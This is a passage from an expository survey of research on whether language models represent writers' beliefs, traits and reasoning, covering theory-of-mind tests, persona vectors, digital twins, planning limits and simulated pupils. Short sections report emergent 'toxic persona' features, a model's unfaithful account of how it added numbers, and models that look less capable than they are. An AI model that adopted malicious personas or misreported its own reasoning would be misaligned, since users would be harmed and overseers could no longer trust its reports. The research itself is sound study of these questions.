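A network may track beliefs in stories that follow a researcher's template but fail on an unusual one. Tomer Ullman showed this in 2023 with a familiar test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed versions altered to remove the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent.

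Later models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 made only one partial mistake on a set of psychological tests, and that a Claude model did significantly better in one experiment with its reasoning mode on. It attributes the improvement mainly to models becoming generally more capable and partly to their learning to reason at length before answering. It also suggests that making the bag transparent was not a trivial change, since a reader has to picture the scene to see why it matters.

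The disagreement continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, grants that the strongest models match people on many of these tests but still calls the performance brittle under simple changes. When a model succeeds by writing out its reasoning, its success is little evidence of what it can infer in a single forward pass.

The tests by Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, are closer to ordinary prediction. They compared the probabilities that 41 models with public weights, both base and post-trained, gave to "box" and "basket" at the end of a story like John's. The 192 passages were variants of 12 stories, which varied whether John was present when the book moved and which place the text mentioned first and last. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether John was present. The average accuracy was 56.4 per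 cent, where guessing gives 50. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, including the base model, scored highest at 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people.

These scores are lower than the results of Steele and colleagues suggest, probably because Trott's stories only imply what John knows, while "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" directly states what Carol sees. Scores rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

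Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was within the range of the models' effects, so the statistics of language could account for it, but not for the main effect of what John knew, which was considerably larger in people than in any model. The view of models as pattern-learners emphasizes cues like the verb, but the verb can't explain why 14 models also responded to John's absence.

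### Traits of characters and of the assistant

Research on goals is less developed than research on beliefs, and much of it is about traits rather than goals. Marks and colleagues collect the main findings in support of their persona selection model.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, as in the insecure-code experiments. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature they named "toxic persona" had become more active in the malicious versions. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In pre-training documents, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters.

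In a 2025 paper with Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues similarly found directions in the activity of chat models, called persona vectors, for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a direction to the activity produced the corresponding behaviour, and prompts, examples and training data could all shift the activity along it. The "evil" direction breaks down into finer features for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation.

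This breakdown makes it less clear what the direction represents. Insults and conspiracy theories are features of text, so a direction that combines them may track a type of text as much as a type of person. Even if it tracks a type of person, it represents a trait rather than a goal. Two wicked characters, one seeking an inheritance and the other revenge, would share the "evil" direction but write very different letters. Such a trait is therefore closer to grade 1 than to grade 2.

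Both studies changed the assistant's behaviour, whereas the evidence that the representations come from pre-training concerns characters and, in some cases, ordinary people. Anthropic researchers had earlier found features for secrecy and sarcasm that responded strongly to pre-training samples of people showing those traits, and that produced the traits in the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that an axis separating the assistant from other characters also exists in base models, where it seems to represent people with an assistant's qualities. Marks and colleagues caution that representations left over from pre-training may simply be easier to interpret, in which case researchers will tend to find those and miss new ones.

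*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used the US Congress as labelled data to train probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found a partisan direction that also affected what the model generated. Members of Congress are real people with real opinions, but a network could associate a speaker's party with vocabulary without representing any particular opinion. The result therefore falls between grades 1 and 2.

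The closest evidence on a writer's goals comes from *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which tests whether a network represents the communicative intent of the person writing to it. It matched the wording of the messages, tested its probes on phrasings left out of their training, and used a classifier that only counted words as a baseline. It concludes that models represent intent more reliably than they act on it. But the researchers built the messages to have particular intents, so the messages didn't come from people pursuing goals of their own.

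### From characters to the writer

Applying the findings about characters to writers requires assuming that the network can use a writer's name or voice to select that writer's version of the facts, as it used the question in the experiments. Suppose a volume of letters includes one from Anna to Ben about the blue cup she left on his shelf, then one from Ben to Carol saying he has painted it red as a surprise for Anna. The next letter begins "Dear Ben" and has Anna's signature at the end. To predict "blue" in that letter, the network must use what Anna believes, without a phrase like "Anna thinks" to signal it. It would have to rely on the letter's heading, or on the username above a forum post.

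Models plausibly use one mechanism for both characters and writers, because training rewards this on forums and collections of letters, where many people are both characters in the text so far and writers of the next part. But nobody has both roles in the stories used by Zhu, Prakash, Steele and their colleagues. Those stories also have a reliable narrator who states what each character saw, and most writers have no narrator to do that for them.

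A single writer who is wrong is harder still to model, because such a writer states the false belief as fact, without an "I believe" before it. In the experiments by Steele and colleagues, the neutral prompt elicits the narrator's version of the facts by default. The network has to distinguish the writer's version from what it learned in training. The heads described in *Mechanist* make a similar distinction, but for beliefs that the prompt assigns explicitly.

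For traits, the assumption is that the same representation is active for a villain's lines and for a malicious author, and that the network distinguishes both from a kind author who writes villains. Testing this would require text with cruel characters written by gentle authors and gentle characters written by cruel authors. Without such a test, steering the assistant with a "toxic persona" feature shows that the network can generate a type of speaker, but not that it infers a writer's character from ordinary text.

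### What a person's views add to their demographics

Inferring a writer's beliefs improves a model's predictions only if knowing those beliefs helps more than knowing just the writer's age, sex and politics. Studies of simulated survey respondents test this directly. Researchers describe a real person to a model, including the person's views, and ask it to answer questions as that person would. The model therefore doesn't have to infer the views. In terms of the sum over types of writer, these studies supply the type and test only the second factor, what such a writer would say next.

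Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the interviews to a model. They then compared the model's answers with the participants' answers on the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, and on personality tests and economic games. Because people don't always answer the same way twice, each score is the model's match with a person's answers divided by how well that person matched their own answers from two weeks earlier. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the model matches 68 per cent, the score is 85.

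According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, agents based on interviews scored 85 on the survey. Agents given only demographic information scored about 70, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives later figures of 83 and 74, which reduce the advantage of interviews from about 15 points to 9. Knowing what people think and have lived through still clearly improves the score.

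A much larger test found almost none. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public data set of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each. Models given these answers, known as digital twins, had reached an average accuracy of 72 per cent on questions held out for testing. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and GPT-4.1 answered as each person's twin. In both tests, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers rank people on each question.

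| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Only 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given 500 answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, but their correlation with people's real answers was higher. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics might say 3 for both, while twins with the 500 answers might say 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair is in the right order. The improved correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people, compared with about 2 per cent for demographics.

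Part of the disagreement with Park and colleagues is about measurement. Park's team computed correlations across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that by knowing which opinions are popular with nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues computed them across people for each question, so a model has to tell people apart to do well. They also point out that Park's interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's subjects.

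The twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic versions (average distance 0.132) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on the best GPT-4.1 result, a correlation of 0.232. All the main tests used post-trained models, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at answering as members of a group. A base model might make better use of a person's views.

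Survey questions are also a hard test because they jump to new subjects. In an essay, the next sentence usually concerns what the writer has just been discussing, so earlier views should help more. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case. They gave models people's past answers from LISS, a long-running Dutch panel survey, and tested them on the same people's later answers. The past answers brought the overall spread of responses closer to the real one, especially on stable attributes and values, but predictions for individuals remained limited. The models also failed to reproduce which answers tend to occur together in the same respondent, the pattern that would let a reader infer one of a writer's beliefs from another.

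## Whether a network follows the writer's steps or its own

A person's views and aims shape a text through thinking, which can take any amount of time. A pupil working out 19 × 23 can suspect a mistake and start again before writing the answer. A network that predicts the answer immediately has a single forward pass, with the same number of layers for 437 as for the last word of a nursery rhyme. The strong form of grade 3, in which the network takes the writer's own steps, requires those steps to fit into that pass.

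### A fixed number of layers

Andreas raised this problem for planning, which can require a longer search than a fixed number of layers allows. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a related limit for any model that computes each next-token probability in time that grows only modestly with the length of the text, as transformers do.

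Suppose a puzzle setter has a price list of 40 dishes. She picks some, adds up their prices, and prints the list, the total and then her selection. Anyone can check the finished puzzle by adding. But to give the first dish the right probability, a predictor has to know which of about a trillion possible selections reach that total. Lin and colleagues show that for some kinds of text, scoring a finished text is easy but even approximating the next-token probabilities is hard. More training doesn't help, because the network would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

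The result applies to more than Yudkowsky's products and factors, and it suggests a way around the difficulty. A model with a hidden variable can choose the dishes first, without printing them, and then write the total and the selection. Such a model can write puzzles easily, but it becomes hard to compute the probability of a puzzle that someone else wrote.

A writer's unwritten decisions therefore matter in theory. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much by comparing a generator that can carry k bits of private memory from one token to the next with one that has only the visible text. The second can approximate the first if it is roughly 2^k times as large. For example, a novelist who decides before chapter one which of eight guests is the murderer holds three bits in private. A network without private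 memory could approximate this with about eight times the work, by weighing all eight plots at every word. For a plan of 40 bits, the factor is about a trillion.

Writers also go back and revise. Arnon and colleagues show that, under a common cryptographic assumption, a generator that can insert tokens anywhere can efficiently produce texts that no efficient left-to-right generator without private memory can produce. For example, the inserting generator can write two primes and then put their product in front of them.

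These are all worst-case results. Ordinary prose seldom contains such puzzles, and a network loses little predictive accuracy by not knowing a three-bit secret. The results also don't show which steps a trained network takes on a problem it has enough layers to solve.

### Addition and rhyme in one forward pass

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small post-trained model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million features, and traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to test whether its output changed as the trace predicted. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published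 cases from those successes. Their findings are therefore evidence that a mechanism exists in this network, but not that it is typical.

The first section proposed testing 19 × 23 by replacing an intermediate result and seeing how the answer changes. Researchers applied this test to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the network took the step through Texas, as a person probably would, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

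To add 36 and 59, the network took two paths at once. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorized fact that their sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which was the answer.

The school method also uses a memorized fact about 6 and 9, but the pupil then carries the 1 and adds 3 + 5 + 1. The researchers found no carrying in the network. It reached the pupil's answer by a partly different route, so it meets the weak form of grade 3 but not the strong form. A wrong answer of 85 wouldn't show which method produced it either, because a pupil who forgets the carry gets 85, and so would the network if its rough estimate fell just below 90.

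The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through weight adjustments that nobody designed. On this account, the explanation is a good prediction of what a person would write about the sum. The network can therefore represent the pupil's method well enough to describe it without using it.

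The same last-digit feature was also active in texts whose writers weren't adding. In a list of references, one entry cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, followed by the year. *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The network computed the year from the volume number. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The scientist who wrote the reference presumably copied the year from the journal and had no need to add. This counts against the idea that a network can lower its loss only by retracing the writer's thoughts.

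The model's handling of rhyme looks more like what a person does. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model phrased the line differently so that it led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

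Like the network, some poets choose the rhyme first and then write toward it. But a poet would normally settle on one word, while the network had at least two candidates active. A predictor needs more than one because someone else's poem might use any of them. The plan doesn't require private memory, because the network can compute the candidates from the first line. The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they studied, and they don't know whether the model improvised the rest or their tools missed the plan.

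A failed experiment gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, a 2025 paper, tried to exploit the supposed lack of foresight in models that write from left to right. It compared each word's probability given only the earlier words with its probability given the later words as well. This measure separated human from machine text no better than chance. The paper attributes the result to internal planning by the models, but the measure may just have been poor.

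### Plans that next-token training fails to teach

A network may be able to represent a plan and still not learn to make one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a task built from small maps. On each map, several separate paths lead away from a starting point. The text lists all the links in random order, names the start and the goal (the far end of one path), and then gives the correct path point by point. The easy solution is to work backwards from the goal, finding the link that leads to it, then the link that leads to that point, and so on.

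Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, trained on 200,000 examples until they fitted the examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did only as well as if they had guessed the first step, so with five paths they were right about one time in five.

This happens because, during training, a network predicting the third point of a path already has the correct first and second points in its input, so it only has to find the link that starts at the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They confirmed it by giving trained networks a random first point. The networks nearly always followed the path from that point to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

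With five paths, the cheat has an average loss of 2.3 bits on the first point and zero on the later ones. An ideal predictor would have zero loss on every point, so planning does lower log loss in this task. But once the later points are easy, the network can learn the plan only from the first point, and working back correctly through most of the links doesn't reduce its loss until it gets every link right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that finding the full procedure this way can take a search that grows exponentially with the length of the path.

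Networks solved the task when they were trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Some networks trained to predict the whole path without seeing any of it also succeeded, but only on the easier maps. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that networks trained without a fixed prediction order solve the task reliably. The networks were therefore capable of the computation, but didn't learn it from ordinary next-token training.

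This seems to conflict with the rhyming couplets, but there, unlike in the map task, partial progress improves prediction. A network that has learned only that the line will end in something like "-abit" already predicts its last word better, and it can develop planning from that. This explanation is a guess, since nobody in these studies traced how the rhyme planning developed.

Stories may be more like the maps. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a novel that opens with a conflict, gives a backstory, and then uses the backstory to resolve the conflict. The novelist has to think of the backstory before the conflict. A network could learn to predict resolutions from the two earlier parts without ever learning that the conflict was designed around the backstory. They conjecture that such a network would write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings, but acknowledge that this is hard to test.

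Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, start from the same mismatch, that people usually know their goal before their wording. They rearrange the training text without changing the network. They copy a piece of a document to a chosen earlier point, enclose it in special markers, and train on a mixture of altered and unaltered documents. In the map task, they insert a stretch of the later path before the first step, leaving out the first step and the goal. The figures below are for the version in which the inserted stretch varied at random.

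| Map | Ordinary training | Trained with insertions, answers directly | Trained with insertions, writes its own waypoints first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 paths, length 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 paths, length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 paths, length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

On short paths, the networks solved the task even when they answered directly, so the altered text had taught them something they could do in an ordinary forward pass. On the long path, they had to write down part of the route before taking the first step. In a second task, which follows a known algorithm for analysing graphs, accuracy on the largest problems rose from 27 to 48 per cent.

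The inserted piece comes from later in the text and is only a rough substitute for what was in the writer's mind. It shows where the text is going, so it is closer to the writer's goal (grade 2) than to the reasoning that led there.

### Supplying the missing thoughts

Text on the web mostly records the results of thinking. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the thinking itself as a hidden variable, generate a version of it and train on that. If z stands for the thoughts behind a text, the probability of the text is

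p(text) = Σ_z p(z) × p(text | z)

This has the same form as the sum over types of writer, but it sums over every possible train of thought, so nobody can compute it directly. Ruan and colleagues use plausible examples of such thoughts instead. They split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than the one they were training, write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage.

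They then continued the pre-training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In a random half of cases, the thoughts came before the passage, which teaches the model to think and then write. In the rest, the thoughts came after the passage, which teaches the model to infer thoughts from a text. The training was still next-token prediction. The results below are from two tests, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems). Each method had a training budget of 8 billion tokens.

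| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Web text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

On MATH, paraphrases that included reasoning (third row) achieved about two thirds of the total gain over repeated web text, though they were not meant to recover what the writers thought. Much of the improvement in the fourth row therefore probably comes from training on GPT-4o-mini's worked reasoning. The rest seems to depend on matching thoughts with passages, since accuracy fell to 22.4 per cent on MATH and 20.2 per cent on GSM8K when the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages.

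Ruan and colleagues also tried to reduce the dependence on a stronger model. After a first round with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, the trained model wrote four candidate thoughts for each new passage and chose among them at random, with the chances weighted by

weight = p(z, text) / q(z | text)

Here, p(z, text) is the probability the model gives to the thoughts followed by the text, and q(z | text) is the probability that it proposes those thoughts after seeing the text. The weight favours thoughts that are plausible on their own and make the passage easier to predict. A new model trained on the chosen thoughts then wrote better ones. Performance on MATH improved over three such rounds, and over four when measured after fine-tuning.

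None of this checks the generated thoughts against the writer's. Ruan and colleagues call them a proxy for human thoughts, and nobody recorded what the web pages' writers were thinking. The weighting doesn't check them either, because it rewards any thoughts that lead to the text. For the lighthouse log, it would reward "drowned sailors bring the fog" and "cold water brings the fog" equally. GPT-4o-mini's thoughts also read like a textbook. For a page on a statistical method, they explain why one centres the data first, which an expert would hardly stop to think about, and they contain none of the false starts a beginner would make. The experiment shows that adding plausible reasoning to a text makes it more useful for training, but not whether a network trained on the text alone reconstructs the reasoning.

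Ruan and colleagues describe two related projects. Zelikman and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to generate "thought tokens" while processing ordinary text, so the thoughts didn't come from a stronger model. Geiping and colleagues (2025) addressed the fixed number of layers by training a network that runs the same layers repeatedly before it predicts. They found that its internal activity tends to settle as the layers repeat. The repetition gives the network more room to follow a writer's steps, but no added reason to expect that it will follow them rather than its own.

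### Reasoning on the page

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on total computation, because each new token brings another forward pass. *PENCIL* (2025) explains this using a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A model that generates one token at a time can imitate such a machine if each token records one of the machine's moves. The fixed number of layers then limits only the computation between one token and the next. Andreas notes that every token used for these steps leaves less room in the model's input for describing the person whose reasoning it should simulate.

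The order in which a network writes its steps matters as much as how much it writes. In the map task, a network that wrote the path backwards from the goal had an easy problem at every step. Steps written after the answer can't have helped produce it, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was no evidence about how it had added the numbers.

Suppose a network continues the pupil's page with the lines 19 × 3 = 57, 19 × 20 = 380 and 57 + 380 = 437. These lines follow the pupil's method, but the network may not work out each line as the pupil would. It may recall that 19 × 3 is 57, and it may get 437 by combining a rough size with a last digit, as Haiku did for 36 + 59. Matching the pupil only from line to line would be enough to predict how the pupil's method carries over to larger numbers, but not to predict which additions the pupil finds hard.

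A network might also not use the steps it writes. Haiku can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass, so if it wrote out the school method first, the answer might still come from its own two paths. Written steps are better evidence of how a network reached its answer when the problem is too hard for one pass, because the network then has to get its intermediate results from the text. On the longer maps, for example, the networks guessed without waypoints and mostly succeeded with them.

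A model's training affects how human its reasoning steps are likely to be. A base model that writes out a solution is predicting what a person would write, including the order in which they would work. Much of the later training for reasoning instead rewards a model for answers that a program can check, as Ruan and colleagues note for mathematics and coding. That reward is the same for any method that gets the right answer, whether or not a person would use it.

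A chatbot that reasons in a hidden scratchpad effectively has the private memory that Arnon and colleagues describe. It could choose two large primes in its scratchpad and then print their product followed by the primes, as the teacher did. This would not help it predict the next line of the teacher's list, because the teacher's choice of primes is not in its scratchpad. Reasoning in private makes a model better able to write as people do, but to predict a particular person it still has to infer what that person was thinking. An accurate prediction has to average over the different things the writer might have been thinking. If the model samples one line of thought and predicts from that alone, it repeats the mistake of the predictor that settled on the "whilst" type at odds of 4 to 1.

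## Whether a model can reproduce the mistakes of a weaker reasoner

Predicting a writer's mistake, such as the pupil's 417 for 19 × 23, is a better test of whether a model follows the writer's steps than predicting a right answer, because different faulty methods lead to different wrong answers. A model that can only find right answers will also mispredict anyone who reasons badly.

Suppose two pupils, Ann and Joe, are learning to subtract. In each column, Ann always takes the smaller digit from the larger, regardless of which is on top. Joe borrows a ten when he needs one but forgets to take it off the tens column.

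| Problem | Right answer | Ann | Joe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| 64 − 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

A model that answers 25 to the first problem matches both pupils, so we can't tell from that answer which faulty method it used, if any. The pupils' answers differ only on the second problem. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) starts from the same ambiguity and generates several lines of reasoning that could lead to one wrong answer. A convincing test therefore needs many problems, including some that the pupil gets right.

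### Predicting a weak player's moves

Chess suits this kind of test because ratings measure a player's skill and a chess program can grade each move. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network, *Maia-2*, on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move a person would play. Its input is the position and both players' ratings, sorted into 11 bands. The main training penalty is log loss on the move the person made, which penalizes the network for predicting any other move, even a better one.

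Maia-2 predicted the exact move a person made 53 per cent of the time on average. The chess programs Stockfish and Leela, which try to play the best move, matched people's moves between 38 and 45 per cent of the time. The gap was widest for players rated up to 1600, where Maia-2 reached 52 per cent and Stockfish and Leela between 36 and 40. Perfect accuracy is impossible because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

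Bad moves were still the hardest to predict. Tang and colleagues attribute this to people trying to avoid mistakes, which makes their remaining mistakes more random. But Maia-2 outperformed an earlier network trained on people's moves by a wider margin on blunders than on the best moves, so it had learned something about how players go wrong.

### Less knowledge or a different use of it

In some positions, Maia-2 predicts a blunder when given a beginner's rating and the best move when given a strong player's rating, using the same weights. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations. The first is that a low rating leaves the network with less knowledge of the position, so it may not detect, say, an attack on the queen. The second is that the network detects the attack at every rating, but the attack has less influence on the predicted move when the rating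 is low.

The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which the prediction was a blunder at the lowest rating, switched to the best move at some higher rating and never switched back. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

The network's knowledge was measured with probes for 172 yes-or-no facts that a program can work out from the board. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others concern forks, in which one piece attacks two more valuable ones, or pieces pinned to their king. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained on the network's activity at the highest rating were about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest.

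This counts against the first hypothesis, but only for facts of this kind. The result is also less surprising given the network's design. Maia-2's first layers process the board without access to the ratings, and later layers add to their output, so simple facts about the board can easily survive. Tang and colleagues probed the network in 2024 and found that whether the player could capture the opponent's queen was equally readable at all ratings, while Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became more readable as the rating rose. A low rating may therefore weaken the network's evaluation of who is winning but leave simple facts intact. The 172 concepts also leave out anything that requires planning several moves ahead.

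To test the second hypothesis, Jiao and colleagues tried to get strong moves out of the network at low ratings. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activity into a choice of move, separately for each of 71 concepts. The target was the best move, which Maia-2 already predicted at the highest rating. In the other experiment, they left the weights unchanged, used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features associated with a concept, and amplified those features. The table shows how often the network predicted the best move on new positions.

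| Player's rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept's features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying the features barely changed the probes' accuracy, and retraining the last layer couldn't change it, because the probes read activity from earlier layers. A last layer retrained only on activity from the highest rating still reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band. So the information needed for a much better move was present at low ratings, in nearly the same form as at the highest rating.

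The 82.8 per cent probably overstates how much the network had learned on its own. The researchers kept only positions in which the best move dealt with the concept being tested. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move will usually be to capture on e5, so the retrained layer could do well just by learning to favour such captures. This would also explain why the retrained layers did worse than the original on positions that turned on other concepts, in every rating band but the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take that drop as evidence that each layer recovered knowledge of its own concept, but their data fit both explanations. Steering has a milder version of the problem, because the experimenters chose which concept to amplify.

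### What Maia-2 shows about emulating a weak player

A beginner who loses a queen often did not see the threat. Maia-2 apparently represents the threat but predicts the blunder anyway. It predicts the beginner's move, as the weak form of grade 3 requires, but probably without overlooking the threat as the beginner did.

There is good reason to expect an accurate predictor to work like this. If six in ten players at some rating overlook an attack on their knight and the other four move it to safety, a network minimizes its loss by giving the safe moves a total probability of 0.4, which it can hardly do without detecting the attack. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could imitate a speaker's mistakes without being prone to them, and in chess Maia-2 comes fairly close to this.

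*Playing Dumb* tests only positions in which Maia-2 finds the best move at high ratings, so its results can't show whether Maia-2 lacks knowledge in positions where it errs at every rating. Maia-2 also receives the rating as an input, whereas a language model has to infer a writer's ability from the text. Karvonen's chess network inferred ability this way, and adding a "skill" direction improved its play.

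The experiments also don't locate the mechanism that produces the weak play. The rating enters Maia-2 in the blocks before the last layer, and the last layer is the same for every rating. Retraining the last layer can compensate for the rating's earlier effects without showing where they occurred. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way, and they point out that writing has no equivalent of a chess rating or of a complete list of the relevant facts.

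Their result matters for anyone who tests what an AI system can do, because a network that predicts or plays a weak reasoner can look less capable than it is, even when it isn't concealing its abilities.

### Simulated pupils

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils, and lesson designers can test lessons on them. Older simulations were programs with explicit faulty rules, an approach that dates back to 1982 work on pupils' procedural "bugs". A program with a pupil's faulty rule makes the same mistakes as the pupil for the same reason, but somebody has to write out every rule. With a chatbot, the user only has to tell it to act as a pupil who struggles with subtraction.

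Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that this convenience comes with a "competence paradox". A model that has learned to subtract keeps that ability when it imitates a novice, so the imitation depends on knowledge that the novice lacks. They set three requirements for a valid simulation, which can be illustrated with Ann. First, the model must answer 26 to 52 − 38 and make the same kind of mistake wherever a pupil would need to borrow. Second, its explanations must come from the same misconception and stay consistent over a long conversation. Third, it must get 64 − 21 right, as Ann would, and not drift into random errors.

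*Playing Dumb* supports the premise that a model keeps its knowledge when it imitates a novice. But Maia-2 predicts novices' chess moves well, so retained knowledge does not by itself prevent a model from imitating weaker players. Chatbots may struggle because their training never taught them how a particular kind of novice uses limited knowledge.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested whether an assigned misconception stays stable when models playing pupils receive feedback. Feedback such as "remember to take the borrowed ten off the tens column" would help Joe, for example, but not Ann, who never borrows. The models abandoned the role and corrected their answers at similarly high rates whether the feedback addressed their own misconception, addressed a different one or only told them that they were wrong.

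Other researchers have found less dramatic failures. According to *StudentSim* (2026), Scarlatos and colleagues found that simulated pupils differ systematically from real ones in how many problems they solve and the kinds of error they make. In work by Martynova and colleagues, instructors found simulated students too attentive, their language too sophisticated, and their behavior inconsistent from one turn to the next. Jiao and colleagues cite studies by Benedetto and colleagues in 2024 and Guo and colleagues in 2026, in which success varied with the model and the scale used to describe ability, and simulated novices could retain expert reasoning. A 2025 review, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, lists spontaneous mistakes among the things that these systems still fail to capture.

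Telling a model which mistakes are common helps it reproduce them much more realistically. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of GPT-4's programming bugs with those of real students. Without guidance, GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of errors. When the prompt described the common errors and how often they occur, the mix became realistic. GPT-4 could evidently produce the right errors, but either it hadn't learned how common each one was or it didn't use that information unprompted.

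*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes in its survey that many projects instead fine-tune models on pupils' errors. Fine-tuning can make a model better at predicting mistakes, but it shows little about what the model had already learned from predicting ordinary text.

Most of these failures are also weak evidence about prediction because developers train chatbots to be correct and to accept correction, while imitating a pupil with a stubborn misconception requires being wrong and resisting correction. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models were better than their post-trained versions at answering as survey respondents, and they could also be better at answering as pupils. A better test would give a base model several pages of one pupil's real exercise book and measure the probabilities it assigns to that pupil's next answers, right and wrong.

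### Expecting people to be rational

Adults make systematic mistakes too, and psychologists have measured them closely in choices between gambles. For example, many people prefer a certain 5 dollars to a 50% chance of 11 dollars, although the gamble has a higher expected value (0.5 × 11 = 5.50 dollars).

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five chat models which option a participant would take in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The table compares the two strongest models' predictions with expected value and with people's real choices.

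| Source of the choices | Correlation with the option of higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, answering directly | 0.41 | 0.60 |
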